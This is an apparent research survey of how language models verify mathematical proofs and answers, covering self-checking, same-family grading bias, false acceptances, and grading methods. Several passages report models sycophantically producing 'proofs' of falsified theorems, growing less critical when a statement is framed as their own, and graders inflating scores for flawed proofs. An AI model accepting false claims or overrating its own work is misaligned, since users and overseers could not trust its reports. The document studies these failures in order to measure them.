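Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested 20 models on 48 solutions graded by people. No model agreed with the human grades as closely as the two human annotators agreed with each other. The team had made these solutions by inserting errors into correct ones, so that they could control the kind of mistake in each. Since none of the models had made those mistakes, the experiment could not show whether a model overlooks its own mistakes.

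Formal logic removes human error from the grading, because a program can decide whether each step is valid. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had models write proofs in a simple language for propositional logic, which deals with how statements combine through words such as "and", "or" and "if". Models often wrote proofs containing an invalid step and then rejected the same step when they saw it in isolation. In those cases the model was able to recognize the error but failed to do so in the middle of a long argument, which complicates the idea that models are blind to their own mistakes. A checker that examines one inference at a time could catch some of these errors without a second model.

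### Do models favour their own family?

A checker could also score proofs too highly when they resemble its own writing. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested for this bias. Five models attempted 272 problems from ten areas of mathematics, at the level of an advanced undergraduate or beginning graduate course, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs. Two experts graded each proof whenever possible, and a third resolved disagreements. They gave scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, and 0.9 or above counted as a pass. Seven models then graded the same proofs.

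Comparing raw scores would be misleading, because a checker may give high scores to models from its own family simply because their proofs are good. Gonzalez and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that predicts a checker's score from the human score, the checker's identity and whether the checker and prover belong to the same family. It also includes a term for each proof, to absorb features that raise or lower all the checkers' scores together. The coefficient for "same family" is the extra score that a prover from the checker's own family receives after these adjustments.

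| Family | Checker | Prover | Extra score for a relative | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | −0.0024 | 0.65 |
| Gemini | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Pro | +0.0332 | below 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | −0.0141 | 0.009 |
| GPT | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5 Pro | −0.0086 | 0.050 |

Gonzalez and colleagues call these effects negligible, and they are small compared with the leniency that some checkers showed towards all provers. Three of the four coefficients are negative, meaning that the checker was, if anything, slightly harsher on proofs from related models. The exception is Gemini, the only case where the checker and the prover were the same model. The other three coefficients measure how a model grades a related model's proofs, so they provide little evidence about self-checking.

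Gemini's coefficient might come from the marking schemes. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted them and Gemini 3.0 Pro verified them before human experts revised them, so the criteria may still partly reflect Gemini's standards for a good solution. The checkers also had to give a score before justifying it. They might show more or less favouritism if they wrote out their analysis first.

### Swapping the judge

A simpler test is to replace the checker with one from another family. If each checker favours models from its own family, the ranking of models should change. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *BrokenMath*, made this swap in a study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistake. They altered competition problems to make the statements false, asked models to prove them, and counted how often a model produced a "proof" instead of detecting that something was wrong. OpenAI's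 GPT-5-mini and then xAI's Grok-4-fast classified the responses.

| Model under test | Sycophantic responses, GPT-5-mini judging | Sycophantic responses, Grok-4-fast judging | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.5% | 28.7% | +0.2 |
| o4-mini | 46.3% | 46.1% | −0.2 |
| Grok-4-fast | 39.6% | 40.0% | +0.4 |
| Grok-4 | 43.0% | 43.3% | +0.3 |

With 501 problems, each difference is a net change of one or two responses. The differences for the two Grok models are also the opposite of what favouritism would produce, since Grok-4-fast found slightly more fault with its own responses and the other Grok model's than GPT-5-mini did.

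However, the task was much easier than checking a proof. The judge had both the original problem and the altered one, so it only had to see whether the response had challenged the altered statement, not find a flaw in the mathematics. On 240 responses that Petrov and colleagues labelled by hand, GPT-5-mini's majority verdict separated sycophantic responses from the rest with 98% accuracy, and Grok-4-fast reached 96%. Judges that make so few mistakes can't favour any model by much. The swap supports the scores in *BrokenMath*, but it is weak evidence about harder judgements.

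Another experiment in *BrokenMath* is more relevant to self-checking within the same conversation. Petrov and colleagues asked a model to invent a theorem, replaced its reply with one of their false statements, and then asked it to prove that statement as if it were its own. GPT-5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B behaved much as before, but all the weaker models became more sycophantic, by up to 15.6 points. These models had not written the statement, so they could not have shared the error that produced it. Apparent authorship alone made them less critical. Giving the statement to a fresh copy of the model in a new conversation avoids this particular problem.

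### Accuracy and favouritism are different quantities

The Open Proof Corpus compared how often verdicts were right, and *QEDBench* compared how generous scores were on average. This may be why they seem to disagree about whether it matters that a model checks its own work. Suppose that 40 of 100 proofs are correct. A checker that accepts 12 of the wrong proofs and rejects 12 of the correct ones passes 40 in total, and so does a checker that makes six mistakes of each kind. Neither inflates the average score, but the first is right 76% of the time and the second 88%. A model could therefore be a poor judge of its own proofs without favouring them.

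A model that is blind to its own errors should still inflate its own scores somewhat, because it accepts wrong proofs. If the whole 3.9-point gap in the Open Proof Corpus consisted of extra false acceptances, it would raise the average score on a pass-or-fail scale by 0.039. In *QEDBench*, Gemini, the only model that graded itself, gave its own proofs an extra 0.033. The two gaps are about the same size, although Dekoninck and colleagues call theirs a critical limitation and Gonzalez and colleagues call theirs negligible. The studies also agree on sibling models. *QEDBench* found no favouritism towards them, and o3 and o4-mini judged each other's proofs nearly as well as unrelated models did.

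Whether an effect of that size matters depends on how many of the proofs are wrong and which proofs get the extra generosity. In the Open Proof Corpus test set, 64% of the proofs were wrong, so 3.9 points of extra false acceptances would mean that a model accepts about six more of every 100 wrong proofs when they are its own. In *QEDBench*, the human experts passed 86.4% of Gemini's proofs, and a checker has little room to overrate a proof that already deserves full marks. If all of Gemini's extra score went to the 13.6% that failed, each of those would gain about 0.24, enough to lift a proof from 0.75 past the pass mark. The published coefficient averages over good and bad proofs, so it cannot rule this out.

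## Experiments on problems with known answers

Grading proofs takes so much expert time that experiments like the Open Proof Corpus stay small. When every problem has a known answer, such as a number or a completed Sudoku, a program can mark the answers, and researchers can compare hundreds of pairs of models. But the program doesn't mark the argument behind each answer. In these experiments, the solver is the model that answers the problem, and the checker is the model that judges the answer.

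### Drawing until the checker accepts

A checker can also help a solver to choose between attempts. In rejection sampling, the solver writes a solution and the checker judges it. If the checker rejects it, the solver starts again, and this continues until the checker accepts a solution. With p, t and f as before (the solver's accuracy, and the shares of correct and wrong solutions that the checker accepts), the earlier formula for the reliability of an acceptance gives the chance that this solution is correct. Lu and colleagues, who compared 37 models on nine benchmarks, define the verifier gain as this probability minus the solver's own accuracy:

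gain = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f) − p = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The second form shows that the gain is positive only if the checker accepts correct solutions at a higher rate than wrong ones. The gain is at most 1 − p, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

Suppose that a solver is right half the time and can use either of two checkers:

| | Lenient checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 98% | 70% |
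| Wrong solutions accepted | 30% | 8% |
| Accuracy of verdicts | 84% | 81% |
| Accepted solutions that are correct | 77% | 90% |
| Verifier gain (points) | 27 | 40 |
| Average attempts per problem | 1.6 | 2.6 |

The strict checker gives slightly fewer correct verdicts but improves the solver much more, though it requires extra attempts. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing checkers by gain rather than accuracy.

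Lu and colleagues calculate the gain for a whole benchmark, which overstates the benefit of redrawing solutions until the checker accepts one when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of incorrect ones, and the solver gets one problem right 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Using the solver's average success rate of 50%, the formula predicts that 75% of accepted solutions will be correct. But the solution eventually accepted on the hard problem is usually wrong, and the average over the two problems is only 61%. The 75% figure is correct if the user takes one attempt per problem and discards whatever the checker rejects. They tested the prediction on 144 pairs of smaller models, with up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with a higher calculated gain did improve more, so the measure is at least useful for ranking pairs.

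### GPT-4 as its own critic

Early hopes for self-checking rested on the idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this idea with GPT-4, a model from 2023. In the Game of 24, it had to combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points had the same colour. In Blocksworld, it had to plan how to stack blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle in disguised wording.

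GPT-4 proposed a solution and judged it in a separate query, and any criticism went back to the solver for another attempt. For comparison, an ordinary program that makes no mistakes replaced GPT-4 as the checker. In the simplest version, the program gave no feedback and GPT-4 answered the same question again, which is rejection sampling with t = 1 and f = 0.

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks, up to 15 attempts | Program checks, up to 25 attempts |
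|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 9% | 14% |

Self-checking made GPT-4 worse on three of the four tasks, mostly because it rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its verdicts on graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted 5 of 118 correct solutions (4%) and 7% of wrong ones, so the formula gives a negative gain for any solver. In Blocksworld, where self-checking helped, it accepted 85% of correct plans and 19% of wrong ones.

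Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from many guesses and a reliable checker, and that the content of the criticism mattered little. Blocksworld is again an exception, since GPT-4 reached 87% when the program named the first error, compared with 60% when it said only that the plan was wrong.

### Thirty-seven models on nine benchmarks

GPT-4 checked only its own answers, so the experiment could not show whether a different model would have checked them better. Lu and colleagues compared self-checking with checking by other models, using open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their benchmarks cover competition and school mathematics, logic puzzles, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, science, common sense and general knowledge. Each checker saw the problem and one solution, with nothing to indicate the solution's source.

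On average, self-checking brought the smallest gains, checking by another model in the same family brought slightly larger ones, and checking by a model from a different family brought the largest. Lu and colleagues plot these averages without printing the values, so the order is clearer than the size of the differences. Models that were better at solving problems were not better at improving their own answers. More accurate models accepted more of the wrong answers written by themselves or other models in their family, and slightly fewer of those from other families.

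Some of this contrast may come from the solvers. When a strong model checks models from other families, many of them are weaker than it is. A weak solver has more room to improve, whereas no checker can add more than ten percentage points to a solver that is already right 90% of the time. Weak solvers' mistakes are also easier for checkers to identify, according to *Variation in Verification* (2025).

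The overlap between Lu and colleagues' model families also goes beyond base models and their post-trained versions. Their four DeepSeek models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek trained further, and 29 of the 37 models descend from Qwen. This overlap probably makes the benefit of a truly unrelated checker look smaller than it is.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addressed the first problem in a study of medical images. Six small open models each judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing whose they were. A statistical model adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each solver's errors were. After that adjustment, every model was still more likely to accept its own errors than another model's, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. With ratios in that range, a checker that accepted half of another model's wrong answers would accept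 70% to 90% of comparable ones of its own.

When Jin and colleagues had a model solve a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time, as one would expect if most of the errors were recurring mistakes rather than slips. However, the task involved reading images, which differs from following an argument, and the models were far from the strongest available.

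### Similarity, training and task

If shared mistakes explain the pattern, checkers should do worse when their own solutions are more like the solver's. Lu and colleagues tested this on 24 solver-checker pairs from the same model family and 108 from different families. They converted each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how closely the two models' lists matched. In both groups, more similar pairs had more false acceptances. The gain clearly fell as similarity rose in pairs from different families, but it was too small to show a trend in pairs from the same family.

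A second measure, the log-likelihood, gave the same result. It is higher when the solver's wording is more predictable to the checker. As the log-likelihood rose, the rate of false acceptances also rose, with a slope of 0.46 across families and 0.24 within them, and the cross-family gain fell, with a slope of 0.18.

*Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* reports that outside reward models, which are networks trained to score answers, improved solvers with specialised reasoning training only slightly. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the solvers' solutions and the kind the reward models had learned to score, and proposes training the solver to check its own answers instead.

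Reasoning training made Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models better at checking answers from other model families but worse at checking their own. It raised average solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 models and 35.4% for Qwen3 models. Both groups then wrongly accepted their own answers more often, and their self-checking brought smaller gains than before. Qwen3 models improved more than Qwen2.5 models at checking other families' answers.

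Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work while solving, so another check adds little. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These counts give some support to the similar explanation for the gap on human-graded proofs. The gain from checking also falls partly because a better solver has less room to improve. This limit does not apply to false acceptances, although the wrong answers that remain after training may be harder to recognise.

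The gains also depended on the task, and were largest for school mathematics, competition mathematics, Sudoku and a logic puzzle that asks for values that make a formula true. A checker can test a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box, without solving it. Judging an answer to a factual question takes much the same knowledge as giving one. Checking a natural-language proof involves both kinds of work. A checker can follow a line of algebra without having thought of it, but it may have to know a cited theorem to judge whether the theorem holds under the stated conditions.

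### Self-checking on a larger scale

Lu and colleagues asked for one verdict on each solution. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, used far more computation for checking and got large improvements from a model judging its own solutions. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem. Fresh copies of Gemini then rewrote each solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, searched it for errors and gave a verdict, up to 50 times per solution. They selected the solution with the most favourable verdicts. When the leading solutions scored almost equally but gave different answers, Gemini compared them in pairs, looking for the point where they diverged.

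| Test | One attempt | Most common of 200 answers | Gemini 1.5 Pro checks | Gemini 1.5 Flash checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 problems) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 456 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 119 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 84 |

On one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, 124 of Gemini's 200 solutions gave the wrong answer, 1, and only one gave the right answer, 601. A majority vote would have chosen 1. When Gemini checked the solutions, it gave the one with 601 a score of 0.98 and none of those with the answer 1 a score above 0.36. On this problem, Gemini could therefore recognise an argument that it hardly ever produced.

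The last column gives the results when the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash checked the same solver's work. They were worse than the self-checking results on every test, as one would expect from a weaker checker. Zhao and colleagues did not try an equally strong model from another developer, so their experiment shows that self-checking can work but does not establish whether it is the best choice.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the small gains from self-checking in the 37-model study. Gemini 1.5 Pro predates the models that check themselves at length while solving, and Lu and colleagues also found some benefit for older models. The checker could also use the solver's other attempts. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that several attempts make competing values and interpretations explicit, so a checker can investigate a particular discrepancy that no single attempt would reveal. On LiveBench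 Math, self-checking beat the majority vote by 17 problems, and direct comparisons accounted for ten of them. On MATH, they accounted for all of its advantage.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the full procedure would cost about $650 per AIME problem at 2025 prices. Training a model to check solutions may be cheaper in the long run. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), such training made even small models much more accurate at judging their own solutions, and better at judging other models' solutions.

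### Checking or combining?

Using several models provides more answers as well as more checkers, and the two benefits are easy to confuse. *Beyond Self-Checking* describes Sup, a system that combines nine models from different developers. Sup scored 52.15% on 1,369 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. The best single model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 44.74%. Newer single models have scored higher than Sup.

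Choosing among the nine models' answers by confidence would have scored 49.23%. About 4.5 of the 7.41 points therefore came from having several answers to choose from, and the other 2.92 came from everything else Sup does, including cross-checking parts of solutions and assembling a new answer from the parts that seem sound. Sup found the right answer to only three questions that all nine models had got wrong, which added 0.2 points.

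Even the 2.92 points are weak evidence about how well models check each other's proofs. Sup calculates its confidence from the probabilities that models assign to their words, and does not rely on a model finding a mistake in an argument. Neither comparison tests checking by other models against an equal amount of self-checking. Sup's score also has a margin of error of 2.65 points, and the reference answers are imperfect. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since had to revise the benchmark in *HLE-Verified*.

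Sup AI, the company behind the system, reported a correlation of 0.54 between the results of Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, and 0.75 between those of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. The second figure is close to the 0.77 it gives for models from the same family. Grok 4 was the better model to combine with Gemini, although it answered only 29% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 Pro answered 40%. Adding a weaker model can therefore improve combined answers if its knowledge differs from that of the other models. The same weakness may do more harm in a checker, which has to judge the answers it is given.

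Diversity can also reduce a group's wrong answers without increasing its right ones. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared majority votes by more and less diverse groups of similar ability. On Humanity's Last Exam, the more diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 1.2 fewer right ones, because they more often failed to agree on an answer.

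*Trust but Verify* (2026) comes closer to isolating the checker's effect. GPT-5.5 answered 513 questions from the same exam, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the answers. Overall, 45.6% of the answers were right. The pair marked about half of the answers as high-confidence, and 59.0% of those were right. In mathematics, 61% of all answers and 77% of the high-confidence ones were right.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared equal numbers of reviews by one model and by two, using the planted errors from the earlier study of fresh sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the material. Two fresh copies of it together found 42.7% of the errors, while one fresh copy and GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer.

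### Right answers from wrong arguments

All the experiments that mark final answers share a weakness as evidence about proofs, because a solver can reach the right number through an invalid step or through two errors that cancel. The program marks such a solution as correct, so if a strict checker rejects it for the faulty reasoning, the experiment counts a false rejection. Lu and colleagues instruct the checker to consider whether the reasoning is sound, so their results may make the strictest checkers look worse than they are.

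A model checking an answer can also ignore the argument, solve the problem itself and compare the results. This doesn't work when the task is to prove a given statement, because every attempted proof ends with the required conclusion, whether or not the steps are valid. The model can find an error only by checking the steps.

Zhao and colleagues had language models check a few solutions that reached the right answer by coincidence despite fatal errors. GPT-4o rejected 22% of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33% and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, 80%. GPT-4o also did poorly on solutions with a wrong final answer, rejecting 31%, while o1-preview rejected 69% of those, slightly less than its rate for the coincidentally right ones. The percentages suggest that only nine solutions were right by coincidence, and all three models are old.

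## How strict model checkers are with natural-language proofs

In July 2026, *AdvancedMathBench* measured both kinds of mistake for several recent models. Experts with PhD-level training had judged 888 model-written proofs for problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a student contest. They separated fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation.

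| Checker (July 2026) | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 26.7% | 21.1% | 76.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.5% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% | 66.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same balanced accuracy but tended to make opposite mistakes. Opus accepted most of the wrong proofs and hardly ever rejected a correct one, while GPT-5.2 rejected a third of the correct proofs. GPT-5.5 made fewer mistakes of both kinds than GPT-5.2, so it was better at checking, not just stricter or more lenient. Skill at writing proofs did not guarantee skill at checking them, since Opus was the second-best prover of undergraduate-level proofs in the same study.

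These rates are probably higher than a user would see on ordinary proofs, because the team had discarded proofs that were easy for a smaller model to judge. However, they also count a rejection as correct when the checker's reason was wrong. When a rejection counted only if its explanation agreed with the experts' analysis, GPT-5.5's share of wrong proofs rejected fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a mistaken or incomplete reason. Opus's share fell only from 37.9% to 35.0%. It rejected fewer of the wrong proofs than GPT-5.5, but its reasons for rejecting them were usually right.

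### Seven acceptances, all wrong

Model checkers can be too lenient on hard problems, as a small test from November 2025 shows. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) collected 48 proofs written by GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, 24 for each of the two hardest problems they tried from the 2025 US olympiad (USAMO). They wanted to automate the grading, so they had GPT-5 judge the proofs at a high reasoning setting. It accepted seven, all of which contained critical errors. Giving it a correct solution did not fix this, and neither did taking the majority of five verdicts.

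The paper gives GPT-5's accuracy on these proofs as 87.2%, but 41 correct verdicts out of 48 is 85.4%. With so few proofs, the false acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 27%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the proofs address only two problems. GPT-5 was also much stronger than GPT-OSS, so the errors were not simply too difficult for the checker.

Mahdavi and colleagues note that leading models reach more than 90% accuracy on ProofBench, a collection of 429 graded competition proofs. But the precision, recall and accuracy they publish for one checker imply that about 22% of those proofs were correct, so a checker that rejected every proof would still score about 78%. A checker that accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones scores 90% on any collection, even one with no correct proofs, where every proof it accepts is wrong.

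The 48 proofs may also have been unusually convincing. They came from methods that use extra computation on a problem, typically by generating many proofs and keeping those that a model rates most highly. This removes proofs with obvious errors but keeps wrong proofs whose errors the model misses, and another model may miss the same errors.

A grader can also score well on a benchmark by using cues unrelated to validity. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a small classifier on numerical summaries of the problems and proofs in the Open Proof Corpus. It judged 75.3% of the test proofs correctly without following their arguments, compared with 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. It could do this partly because most of the geometry proofs were wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, separated sections with a row of dashes. Neither pattern helps when all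 the proofs come from one model and address the same problem.

### A wrong proof that GPT-5 accepted

One of the seven proofs concerns problem 5, which asks for which positive integers k the sum

C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ

is divisible by n + 1 for every positive integer n. Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. The answer is that k must be even, and GPT-OSS gave that answer. Its proof that odd values fail is sound. Its proof that even values work has three steps:

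1. Consider tables of zeros and ones with n rows and k columns, in which every column has the same number of ones. If that number is i, each column can be filled in C(n,i) ways, so the number of tables is exactly the sum in the problem.
2. Place the n rows of a table around a polygon with n + 1 corners, and put a star on the remaining corner. Rotating the polygon gives n + 1 different arrangements, so the total number of arrangements is a multiple of n + 1.
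3. Reading the rows clockwise from the star turns an arrangement back into a table. Arrangements and tables therefore match one to one, and the number of tables is also a multiple of n + 1.

The first two steps are correct and the third is false. When the polygon rotates, the star moves with the rows, so all n + 1 rotations produce the same table. There are therefore n + 1 times as many arrangements as tables. The number of arrangements is a multiple of n + 1 however many tables there are, so its divisibility implies nothing about the sum.

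The third step fails for n = 2 and k = 1. The sum is then 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so there are four tables and twelve arrangements, and the step would make 4 divisible by 3. The argument never uses the assumption that k is even, so if it worked, it would also prove the odd case, which the first half of the proof had just refuted. GPT-5 wrote, "The bijection and counting are clear, and the conclusion matches the ground truth." It seems to have credited the proof for its correct final answer, although that answer is not evidence that the third step is valid.

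### Errors that checkers miss

GPT-OSS supported the false third step only by asserting that the two constructions were inverse to each other. This is the same kind of error as an unjustified "clearly", where the proof presents the crucial claim as routine and the checker accepts it without testing it.

Another common error is to apply a theorem when one of its conditions fails. For example, a limit of continuous functions is continuous if the convergence is uniform, meaning that the functions approach the limit at a common rate everywhere, but it may not be if they only converge at each point separately. On the interval from 0 to 1, the functions x, x², x³ and so on converge to a function that is 0 everywhere except at 1, where it equals 1. Gonzalez and colleagues, who had experts grade university-level proofs, cite confusing the two kinds of convergence as an example of a subtle but fatal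 gap in otherwise plausible proofs.

Missing cases are harder to notice because there is no false sentence to find. In one proof that Gonzalez and colleagues discuss, the model treated a graph as finite so that its induction would end. In another, it skipped the requirement that the graph be connected. Trying extreme examples can reveal such gaps. For example, a proof might claim that removing a suitable edge always splits a tree (a connected network without loops) into two parts of similar size. This fails for a star, where every edge joins the centre to a single outer point, so removing any edge cuts off only that point.

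### Altered solutions and partial credit

In October 2026, Ospanov and colleagues used 48 altered solutions to the six problems of USAMO 2025, each marked out of seven. For each solution, the team chose a target mark and altered the proof to lose the corresponding points. The errors they recorded included 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors, 8 computational slips and 6 incomplete justifications. Two experts then marked the solutions independently, and their marks differed by at most one point in 85% of cases.

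TROJAN, the team's method for producing more of these solutions, uses Claude Opus 4.6 to make the alterations. The model receives the problem, a correct solution, the marking scheme, a target score for each part and one human-written example. It writes a flawed proof, then critiques it under separate instructions, checking whether the errors would actually lose the intended points. It revises the proof until the proof passes two critiques in a row, with a limit of five rounds. The team produced 200 solutions this way. Experts marked 50 of them, and about 83% of the intended marks were within a point of the experts' marks.

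Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. The experts scored 0.76 with each other on the 48 solutions. With a correct solution and the marking scheme, the models stayed below 0.70 in the main comparison, and with neither, the best model reached 0.53.

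The extra material also changed how strict the models were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave on average 1.2 to 1.3 points too many with it, depending on its reasoning setting, and 0.4 to 0.6 points too few without it. With the extra material, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's individual marks were off by about 1.5 points on average, but the errors cancelled out, so its average mark was almost exactly right.

An earlier study, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), found the reverse for weak proofs. A checker without a correct solution or marking scheme gave them 1.7 points too many. The difference may come from how the proofs were produced. A correct solution helps a checker spot a model's own failed attempt, because the two diverge. TROJAN-style proofs follow the correct solution closely except at the altered steps, so the comparison can make them look better than they are.

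To improve the marking, Ospanov and colleagues built MABGrader on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each possible mark from 0 to 7 corresponds to a machine. The model first writes a defence of each mark, and then acts as a judge and rates how fair that mark is. After trying each mark once, the program keeps choosing the mark with the highest value of

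average rating + c√(2 ln t / N)

where t is the number of the current round, N is how often the program has already examined that mark, and c sets how much it explores. The second term favours marks that have had little attention, so a single poor rating does not eliminate one. The comparison below gives MABGrader and a majority vote 16 rounds or samples each.

| Model (October 2026) | Agreement, majority vote | Agreement, MABGrader | Average bias, majority vote | Average bias, MABGrader |
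|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.66 | −0.62 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | 0.63 | +1.38 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 0.57 | +1.81 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.35 | +2.15 | +0.20 |

MABGrader helped most where a model had been too generous, though it made Qwen too harsh. A model probably notices more faults when it has to defend a low mark than when it simply reads and scores. None of the four models reached the experts' level of agreement. The method also needs a correct solution and a marking scheme, which a new theorem does not have.

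### Which judges inflate grades, and where

*QEDBench* (Gonzalez et al., 2026) tested seven judges, mostly models from 2025. Human experts passed 67.7% of the university-level proofs. The table gives results for three of the judges. The false rejection rates for Llama and GPT-5.2 Pro are calculated from the other figures.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Failed proofs that it passed | Good proofs that it failed |
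|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was closest to the experts', although its verdicts were not the best. Of every 100 proofs, it passed about 13 that the experts had failed and failed about 8 that they had passed, so these disagreements partly cancelled out in its pass rate.

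Scores were most inflated in combinatorics, where Llama's averaged 0.36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1 and Qwen 2.5 Max's averaged 0.30 too high. Claude Opus 4.5 inflated scores by at most 0.18 in any field, and DeepSeek-V3 by at most 0.20. But in complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs 0.14 too low and Grok 4 scored them 0.15 too low. Both models took off points for skipping standard steps in contour integration, a technique for evaluating integrals, while the experts accepted these omissions.

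This pattern may partly reflect the quality of the proofs rather than the field. Judges have more room to overrate bad proofs, and combinatorics had many of them. Only 27.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's combinatorics proofs passed, and 9.1% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's. Proofs in complex analysis were much better, so judges had more room to underrate them than to overrate them. The average bias in each field therefore does not establish that wrong proofs in combinatorics are harder to detect.

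Llama and Qwen showed a weak tendency to give higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting (correlations of about 0.16 and 0.17), while GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency. The judges were still lenient when asked for a simple pass or fail.

### Rejecting sound proofs

A model checking a proof can be stricter than a mathematician. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared a model's grades with those of graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants. The two groups of assistants agreed on the quality of 86.7% of solutions, while the model agreed with the graduates on 67.3%. The model often found real mistakes but treated minor ones as major. It also required more explicit reasoning, and sometimes gave lower grades to solutions that took a different approach from the instructor's.

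Checkers also had trouble with unfamiliar approaches in other studies. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges and found that 60–65% of the mistakes by the best three were false acceptances. But they also rejected some correct competition solutions that used uncommon notation or non-standard derivations. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* describes a valid geometry solution that used coordinates and mislabelled one point. The checker treated every later relation between angles and lines as unjustified. A human marker would probably have corrected the label and read on.

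*RefGrader* (2025) suggests why models have trouble grading a proof that takes a different approach from their own. A model that can solve the problem its own way may still be unable to complete the proof it is grading, so it cannot tell whether a gap is easy or impossible to fill. Giving the model several correct solutions using different approaches improved its grading.

A model that is lenient with fluent prose may be much too strict with proofs in an unfamiliar notation. In May 2026, Arkoudas and Batzoglou had models check proofs written in their simple logical language, and every model's most common mistake was rejecting a correct proof. DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 of the correct proofs it checked, and GPT-5.2 rejected 12%.

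### What instructions can change

Changing a checker's instructions can affect its strictness more than changing the model. In November 2025, Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B judge the ProofBench collection in several ways. One set of instructions, from the Open Proof Corpus, allows small errors that are easy to fix. Another tells the model to act as a meticulous olympiad grader, to accept a proof only if every step is rigorously justified, and not to fill any gaps itself. The counts below are approximate, calculated from the published percentages.

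| Way of checking | Correct proofs accepted (of about 94) | Wrong proofs accepted (of about 335) |
|---|---|---|
| Forgive small slips | 74 | 26 |
| General review, stopping at the first error | 63 | 30 |
| Judge each step separately | 34 | 4 |
| Require rigorous justification throughout | 25 | 1 |

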